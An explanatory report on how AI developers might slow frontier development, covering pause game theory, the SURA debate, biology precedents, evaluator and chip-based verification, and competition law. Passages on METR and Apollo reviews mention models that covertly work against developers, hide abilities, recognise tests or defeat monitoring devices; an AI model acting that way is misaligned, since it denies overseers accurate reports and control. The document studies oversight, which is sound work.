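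American reactors became far more reliable, going from less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because all the utilities belonged and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. A company that follows INPO's advice also tends to sell more electricity, since a well-run plant breaks down less often.

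Cooperation was easier for the utilities than it is for AI developers. Most utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a reactor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers. The Hugging Face break-in gave AI developers some of the sense of shared risk that Three Mile Island gave the utilities, but they have no equivalent of the utilities' insurer or of a regulator that can close a plant.

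### Which promises held

Companies were most likely to keep promises that required little of them or benefited them in return. All 16 of the White House signatories described their models' capabilities, and chemical companies prevented accidents at their own plants. It also helped when a promise called for a visible product by a deadline. Most safety frameworks appeared only after the Seoul signatories had agreed on a date for publishing them. The record is poor or unknown for promises that were both burdensome and hard to observe, such as guarding model weights or cutting emissions.

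Whether companies keep burdensome promises seems to depend most on who can change the terms and who can punish a breach. An AI developer can amend its own safety framework by publishing a new one, but a utility that disliked INPO's standards could not simply replace them, because it still needed insurance and a licence. This comparison rests on a handful of cases, and the nuclear industry differs from AI in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. It also provides little direct evidence about slowdowns, because neither INPO nor Responsible Care required companies to hold back their main product.

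By these standards, the six companies will probably hire their auditors on time, because hiring them is cheap and missing the deadline would be embarrassing. The harder case will come when an auditor finds a serious fault shortly before a major launch. The Accord lets the company choose whether to delay the launch or go ahead without telling anyone what the auditor found.

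## Pausing first, or pausing only if others do

AI companies can start a slowdown without a law in two ways. One company can stop and hope the others follow, or each can promise to stop once enough rivals have made the same promise. People often confuse the two. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, and the opponent keeps answering that China will race ahead while America pauses. The supporter would rather discuss whether China might refuse the deal, or accept it and secretly cheat.

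### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a promise that binds its signers only if the number of signers reaches a threshold by a deadline. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target.

The example of five companies in Section 4 shows what such a contract changes. A company that pauses loses 2 points, but its pause gives each of the five companies, itself included, 1 point. Each company therefore gets 3 points if all five pause, but a company that doesn't pause while the other four do gets 4.

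Now suppose the companies can sign a contract that takes effect only if all five sign. If the other four sign, the fifth gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing, because the contract then binds no one. If any of the other four refuses, the fifth gets 0 whether or not it signs. Since signing never leaves a company worse off than refusing and may leave it better off, a company can sign without knowing what its rivals intend.

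However, any one company can block the contract by refusing to sign. A lower threshold avoids this, but the signers gain less and the others benefit without pausing. The table shows the results if exactly enough companies sign to meet the threshold. The last column assumes that each company independently has an 80% chance of signing.

| Signers needed | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | Chance of enough signers |
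|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 3 | No outsiders | 33% |

With a threshold of two, the signers would only break even, so three is the lowest threshold at which they would gain. But companies would probably be less willing to sign at a lower threshold. If a company expected three others to sign a three-company contract, its payoff would be 3 if it stayed out and only 2 if it joined.

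Countries can also agree to a treaty that binds them only once enough others have joined. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, which has not happened. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 countries to ratify it, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. A contract among AI developers could likewise require a minimum share of computing power as well as a minimum number of signatories, so that it would not take effect without the largest developers.

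An assurance contract can start a pause but can't keep it going. Once all five companies have paused, one that secretly resumes gets 4 points instead of 3. Each company could leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if caught cheating. If cheating were always detected, a deposit worth more than 1 point would outweigh the gain. In a stag hunt, the companies wouldn't need deposits, because a company whose rivals have all paused prefers to pause too.

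Another idea is to make cheating physically difficult. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a proposal from a group led by the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. The group assumes that world leaders would want to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that cheating would soon be detected. An assurance contract suits leaders with those preferences.

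Anthropic's conditional commitment of June 2026 was looser than an assurance contract, in which everyone starts on the same date. The commitment had no threshold or deadline, and its condition was that other developers actually slow down. If every company made that promise, all of them could keep it while racing forever, because each would be waiting for the others to slow down first.

A company that signs an assurance contract also gives up some freedom to change its mind, which Anthropic has been reluctant to do. In February, when Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause, a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Unlike that promise, an assurance contract would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

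### "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026, people worried about AI argued over whether a careful company should stop even if nobody followed. Alexander, who thinks it should not, called the opposing position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, which says that safety-minded companies must stop, their safety-minded employees must quit, and safety-minded countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not others carry on. Alexander adds that its supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

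Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a pause that everybody agrees to, including governments. Plan C covers what to do without that agreement. In Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the safety-minded companies widen their lead over the rest, then pause together when AI is about to become extremely dangerous. They put all their effort into making one system safe and release it just before the others catch up.

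Alexander considers Plan A the best outcome but unlikely, so he expects many good futures to depend on Plan C. If the careful companies stop now, they give up the lead that Plan C requires, and companies that ignored the appeal to stop will be in front at the dangerous moment. He thinks SURA would even make a global pause less likely. In his view, SURA makes sense only under some combination of four assumptions: that making AI safe during a race is close to hopeless, that racing is wrong whatever its results, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause.

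Plan C also depends on recruiting enough developers. If a developer three months behind the leaders refuses to join, the leaders can pause for only about three months before it catches up. To use their whole lead over China, they would need nearly every American developer to take part. They would also have to agree that the dangerous moment had arrived, just when racing alone might benefit each of them most. But a late pause would let researchers study the models they were worried about.

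Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees that the importance of Plan C is Alexander's strongest point, but doubts that calls to stop do Plan C much harm. He thinks an extreme version of SURA could hurt it, but tentatively expects reasonable versions to help both plans on balance. He also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks it is equivalent to the openly nationalistic case for speed, which holds that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we must build it first. He judges such reasoning by whether the world would be better if everyone treated one another this way. Plan C does badly on that test because rival companies can each believe that they are the careful one.

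Alexander replied that he accepts the risk that the careful companies will fail to arrange their joint pause. But in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he denies that if they fail, people should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". For example, he thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to give up. He would also like a world without nuclear weapons, but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed.

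Pace instead imagines that drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. Unlike the Ukrainian example, this comparison accounts for the possibility that the careful company's own AI causes the disaster. But it assumes a government that can arrest both groups, and no government has yet taken that role with AI developers.

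Much of the disagreement depends on how much safer the careful company is than its rivals. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if the careful company leads, 40% if a careless rival leads, and 10% if everyone pauses. Stopping for good would then reduce the danger only if the chance that rivals follow is above two-thirds. If the careful company is no safer than its rivals, any chance that they follow is enough. Alexander's argument therefore works best for someone who trusts the leading company much more than the next one.

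### A pause that ends if nobody follows

These figures assume that a company that pauses does not resume. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that it could. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that announces a halt to its frontier training runs, and perhaps to its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the affected staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Irving says that Alexander attacks a weaker plan than this, and that Alexander admits this deep in his own essay.

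The tables in Section 2 show when such a pause could work. Suppose company A pauses publicly and company B then decides what to do. B still races in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it pauses too. By going first, A can therefore get B to pause if B was racing only because it doubted that A would pause.

A time limit greatly reduces how much A can lose by stopping first. If A stops for one round while B races, A gets 0 instead of 2. If B then follows for ten rounds, A gets 4 instead of 2 in each, a total gain of 20. A therefore breaks even if there is a 10% chance that B will follow. If A had promised to stay stopped for all eleven rounds whatever B did, it would need a 55% chance.

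The calculation assumes that A can rejoin the race without lasting damage. If A would eventually lose 10 points in customers and investors from losing one round, the 10% would rise to 50%. A rival that knows the pause is temporary may also wait for it to end.

Irving also argues that pausing first can be easier than promising to pause if others do. A company that acts alone can define its pause around its own teams and projects, and adapt the definition later as others join. A conditional promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and Irving doubts that companies tend to do that.

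He is probably right about the definition, given how differently OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their work in 2026. But a company that will end its pause if nobody follows also needs evidence of whether anyone has. It would have to decide, for example, whether a rival that postpones one training run but continues its other research counts as following. An assurance contract would settle this in advance but would be harder to negotiate. A company pausing first could avoid part of the problem by setting a fixed end date and extending the pause only if a rival publicly committed to a matching pause.

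A limited pause does not fit Alexander's definition of SURA, because such a pause includes a plan for what to do if the race continues. His reply about surrender doesn't rule out a limited pause either. But some people do hold the view he attacked. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls himself squarely pro-SURA and thinks a company on track to destroy the world should "unconditionally" take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei also accepts that Anthropic might have to stop alone, and writes that it would if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This condition is much more demanding than Häggström's.

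Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to apply the limited version to countries. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer to negotiate is serious. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would have development resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

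### Fourteen days

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones is a small example of pausing first. Amodei called it an experiment and did not wait for a rival to agree. It goes a little way towards meeting Sacks's challenge to slow down without government help. The day after the announcement, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would do the same.

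A rival could easily copy the rule, because it consists of one number and doesn't interrupt sales. The rule is harder to check from outside, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and only people inside the company can see which ones its researchers use. Embedded evaluators could confirm that the company follows the rule, which would make its example more persuasive.

Using his group's model, Lifland estimates that if the rule stayed in force throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain.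 Lifland also sees the 14 days as useful practice.

Häggström (2026) is much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, which he considers generous because fewer generations may remain and progress may continue during the waits. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85.

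Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, but a company that adopted the longer wait alone would risk much more. In Lifland's model, the longer wait would delay full research automation by about two months, which could use up most of a company's lead over its nearest American rival. That explains why Anthropic won't go straight to 60 days by itself, but not why it chose 14 rather than, say, 30.

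An assurance contract could offer a middle option between pausing first and waiting for others. Anthropic could keep its 14-day wait and offer to extend it to 60 days if three named rivals promised the same by a set date, provided competition law allowed it. Anthropic would lose nothing if they refused, and their answers would show who was willing.

Anthropic may also have less to lose from slipping behind than it fears. Amodei thinks his "race to the top" works best for the leading company, but he says in a footnote that it still works to some extent for one that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this footnote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's racing to stay ahead leads others to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, which he thinks are still woefully inadequate.

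### When biologists paused first

Biologists have twice stopped risky research on their own initiative. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria could copy genes spliced into them from another organism. Other scientists feared that someone might accidentally create a new disease, for example by putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut.

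In July 1974 eleven prominent researchers, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter saying they would put off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment and asking scientists around the world to do the same. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer both signed, so the pause began with the people who were furthest ahead.

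In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and ruled out the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it supported. Berg, who had helped to organise the pause, later wrote that researchers everywhere had observed it. Nobody had inspected the laboratories, but no serious breach is known.

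The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but often kills them when it does. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year while governments considered new rules. When they ended it, they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting.

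This is close to the limited pause that Irving recommends, and it shows that a short pause can become a longer one. But the two leading teams had already done their most important experiments, and both published the results during the pause, so they gave up less than it might seem.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to pause voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten continue. It did not apply to researchers whose money came from elsewhere. The government ended the funding pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review process.

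A handful of leaders could stop most frontier AI work, as was true of the biologists' research. But the biologists put off only a few kinds of experiment and could work on others in the meantime, whereas AI companies would be pausing the training that produces their main product. A biologist who waited risked losing credit for a discovery but had no shareholders to answer to. Many of the biologists also depended on the same public funder, which could make a voluntary pause a condition of its grants. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government can't stop them by withholding grants.

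Cheating was also less attractive in biology. A scientist who broke the pause would have had to publish the experiment to get credit for it, and colleagues would then have known. An AI company that secretly trained a model during a pause could use it to speed up its own research without telling anyone.

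## How rivals could check one another

An AI company could break a slowdown without publishing anything, so its rivals would need their own ways to detect violations. How hard that is depends on what the agreement restricts.

### What rivals would need to see

Large training runs are the easiest activity to notice from outside. Suppose a run takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and each chip completes 10¹⁵ useful ones per second. Then 100,000 chips working together would need about 116 days. With cooling and networking, they might draw around 200 megawatts. An American company would struggle to hide a site that large, since it needs permits and a power supply. But outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing, because companies use the same machines to train models and to answer customers' questions.

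Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses models in its research, but the company's servers can log who sent each request to a model and when. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts this use, so someone with access to complete logs could check whether the company kept to it.

Small experiments that improve algorithms are the hardest to police. A researcher who tests a new training method on 1,000 chips for a week uses about 0.06% of the computing in the large run above. The logs would record the experiment, but an inspector would have to understand the research to know whether it mattered. An agreement that limited only large runs would still allow these experiments, and companies might shift idle staff and chips to them. Lifland expects little from Anthropic's six-week training delay for the same reason.

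### Why slow detection undoes an agreement

The repeated game in Section 2 assumed that a company notices at once when its rival defects. Suppose instead that it takes k periods. The defector gets 5 points instead of 4 in each of those periods, then 2 instead of 4 in every later period, because its rival has gone back to racing. If w is the weight a company puts on each period relative to the one before, the gains add up to (1 − wᵏ)/(1 − w) and the losses to 2wᵏ/(1 − w). Cheating does not pay as long as

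wᵏ ≥ 1/3.

| Periods before detection | Weight needed on the next period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

Suppose each period lasts a month, and a company sees a one-in-five chance each month that the race will be over by the next. It would then give next month's payoffs at most 0.8 times the weight of this month's. At a weight of 0.8, it would keep to the agreement if its rivals could detect cheating within four months, but cheat if they needed five. Without any checks, rivals might learn about a secret training run only when the model went on sale, which could easily take more than five months.

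When a company can gain more by cheating, its rivals have much less time to catch it. If cheating gains it 20 points per period instead of 5, wᵏ has to be at least 0.89 to deter it. A company with a weight of 0.9 would then cheat if it expected to go unnoticed for two periods.

Checks can work even if they aren't certain to succeed. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching a defector in each period, the company needs a weight of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.1), or about 0.83. A fixed delay of six periods requires the same weight, even though these inspectors would take ten periods on average, because the defector has to allow for the chance of being caught early.

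False alarms can also destroy an agreement that everybody is keeping. If inspectors have a 2% chance each month of wrongly reporting cheating, and rivals respond to a report by racing forever, the agreement has more than a one-in-five chance of collapsing within a year.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to have very little access. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but by May 2024 it seemed to have had no special access since, according to the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Tests of a finished model also come too late to enforce a limit on training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing,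 though it has an interest in the conclusion because it sells evaluation services and has since begun work inside OpenAI.

Outside access to developers' models improved in 2026. In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

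In September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, ABC News reported. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei considers this the key step in making promises about pacing verifiable, and he compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

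American bank examiners have much more power, though. They work for government agencies, the law entitles them to a bank's records, and their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice. Banks pay for much of this oversight through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. Even these powers don't guarantee that a bank fixes its problems. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023.

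On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), also appeared on 18 September. Accenture plainly fails one of the letter's conditions, that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess.

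The nonprofit METR is a better fit. By 15 October six of its employees had workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

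OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November, two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. These are useful safety studies, but the ones Mowshowitz describes would not show Anthropic whether OpenAI was keeping to a limit on its pace of development.

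### Who pays, who hears and who can stop the work

So far, each company has chosen its own evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. An evaluator that depends on a company's money or goodwill has a reason to soften its findings. The AI Evaluator Forum letter therefore asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

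Dependence can be social as well as financial. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

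Evaluators have more freedom to publish than Gyges's criticism might suggest. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the October arrangement, although it can require some redactions. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

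These arrangements don't let evaluators halt a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. This is a serious weakness if evaluators are supposed to keep a company safe, but it matters less if they are supposed to hold rivals to an agreement, because in a repeated game the other companies impose the penalty by returning to racing. The evaluators would only need to tell those companies in time.

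Evaluators would need permission to tell a company's rivals about a breach, and a public report some months later is a poor substitute. The agreement could require evaluators to notify every participant within, say, a week of finding a breach, and it could treat removing the evaluators as a breach too. A company could still revoke their access, as Gyges warns, but its rivals would know that it had.

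### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what outside scrutiny can achieve. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering its models as of 15 July, in which it argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI models acting on goals their developers did not intend) was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that claim for METR on 20 October.

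The reviewers had only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They began before Anthropic offered employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

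Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often. A verdict based on limited capabilities also needs frequent renewal, because each new model weakens it.

METR had much better access for two documents it published on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is close to what a rival in a slowdown would want to know. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

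If rivals had agreed to slow down at such a threshold, this finding would have mattered most, but they would have received it 113 days after the date it referred to. That delay is just within the four-month limit for the company in the earlier example, and even then the finding established only that a crossing was plausible.

METR's reviews show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in every review, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it decided that a model was too dangerous to keep training.

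Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can properly "verify" or "audit" safety yet. Companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good test results may only show that a company trained its models to do well on the available tests. This is a strong objection to an agreement that lets companies continue once their models are "safe enough", but a weaker one to limits on when training may start or how much computing power it may use, since those limits don't depend on judging whether a model is safe.

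### Checks on computing power

Evaluators inside a company depend on the records it shows them, and the company might leave some out. An independent count of its chips would make that harder. If a company owned 500,000 chips and its logs accounted for the work of only 450,000, an evaluator could ask what the rest were doing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking advanced AI chips, because hidden data centres appear hard to detect. Few companies make them, so an inspector could start from their sales records and then visit the declared sites. The inspector could check a random sample rather than every chip. If a company had secretly moved 2% of its chips elsewhere, a check of 200 chosen at random from the register would find at least one missing about 98% of the time.

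Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors could look for this pattern, or an agreement could limit the speed of connections between groups of chips so that the groups could run models for customers but not train one together efficiently. Reinforcement learning makes both methods less reliable, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

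*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification for work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The layers overlap so that a cheat who defeats one may still be detected by another. The paper also discusses simpler aids, such as infrared satellite images and documents from data-centre suppliers. Another is to check building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

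These methods are at very different stages:

| Check | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip counts | How many chips a company has | Possible now, with access |
| Cameras and satellite images | Moved chips or undeclared sites | Existing technology |
| Reports from cloud providers | Large amounts of rented computing | Possible now, with a contract or rule |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Possible now, with legal protection |
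| Devices attached to chips | Whether chips are training a model | Needs development and testing |
| Security features inside chips | Whether chips are following the rules | Needs new or modified chips, so probably years |

Both papers find that much of the more ambitious verification technology is not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often take its place, so inspectors could start with visits while engineers developed better tools. American companies could open their sites to the same inspectors fairly quickly if they wanted to, but rival governments would find that much harder.

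Reporting by cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would be a weaker check on Google and Meta, because they own many of their data centres and would be reporting on themselves. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and Amazon, so Google has some knowledge of how much a competitor uses. Governments could require companies to send such figures to a neutral body instead. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

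Whistleblowers are the cheapest check and one of the few that could expose small experiments. If 100 employees know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given month, there is a 63% chance that at least one will report it that month. The real chances are unknown, and employees who own shares may prefer to stay quiet, but a report becomes more likely as more people know about the project.

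More capable AI could weaken the technical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build tools that withstand highly capable AI adversaries. Models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software might also find them in a monitoring device. Friendly testers would need to attack such devices repeatedly before rivals relied on them.

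### Inspection and trade secrets

Reviewers with more access have so far had more of their work redacted. The October reviewers saw only Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review. METR saw far more for the November assessment, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors go faster.

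Redacting a report can be reasonable even when the goal is a slowdown, because a report that explained the leader's methods would help everyone behind it go faster. But companies could use the same argument to hide a breach. METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly which parts of its reasoning are hidden.

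The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow redactions only for a limited time. That suits AI research, because a training method loses much of its commercial value once rivals have found it or something better. Releasing the redacted material later would help people judge old decisions, but a delay of a year would be far too long to deter cheating.

For current decisions, rivals may need to know only whether each training run was within the limit. An evaluator could see the date and size of every run and share only that answer with the other companies. Yonadav Shavit proposed a more technical version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The company would later show a record of the run to inspectors, who could repeat parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. Rivals would not have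 to see the model, though the inspectors would still need a secure place to work.

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could compare the two companies without passing either one's methods to the other. Holding both companies' secrets would make it a valuable target for spies, and a careless employee could do a lot of damage. The companies would have to trust it with those secrets and believe its answers without seeing the evidence.

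Rivals can check compliance with some rules more easily than with others. A company could reasonably accept a trusted inspector's word that its rival had waited 14 days before using a new model in research. It would have less reason to accept an unexplained judgement that the rival's safety work was good enough to resume training, because two competent inspectors might disagree. Anthropic's decision in January about whether to begin its delayed pretraining run will depend on a judgement of this kind.

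## When competition law forbids rivals to slow down together

Even if AI companies could verify a joint slowdown, they might break the law by agreeing to one. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) is meant to stop rivals from holding back together. On paper, an agreement among developers to train less looks much like an agreement among oil producers to pump less.

In the repeated game of Section 2, rivals keep restraining themselves because each expects the others to race after a defection. Cartels hold together in the same way, and competition authorities try to break them up by destroying the trust between members, the same kind of trust that a slowdown depends on. The US Justice Department, for example, offers immunity to the first member that confesses.

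### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover most business contracts, so American courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, "per se", meaning without considering the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefit to competition.

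Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause as an output limit and condemn it per se. He quotes a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se. However, the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers would find it harder to use that argument, since they already sell models without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

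Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. A company that pauses alone does not violate Section 1, and neither does a rival that independently decides to copy the pause. But a court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even if nobody signed anything.

Customers who win a competition case receive three times their loss, and any one of the companies can have to pay the whole amount. Suppose business customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models, and a court finds that a six-month slowdown made the service worth 5% less to them. They would have lost $2.5 billion on the $50 billion they spent in those six months, and the damages would be $7.5 billion. Executives can also go to prison for up to ten years, although prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for blatant cartels.

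The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It mentions innovation explicitly, banning agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Companies can escape the ban if they prove four things:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
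3. The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
4. The agreement leaves competition alive in a substantial part of the market.

A pause would have trouble meeting the first condition, because its purpose is to slow technical progress, though the companies could reply that a catastrophe would slow it much more. To meet the third, they would have to explain why separate pauses, or a law, would not be enough. The fourth conflicts with the game theory, since a slowdown works best when every leading developer joins. A short waiting period might still pass, because the companies would keep competing on price and reliability.

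The European Commission has allowed some agreements between competitors and punished others. In 1999 it exempted an agreement in which the makers of most of Europe's washing machines stopped selling their least energy-efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement.

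### Carmakers and engineers

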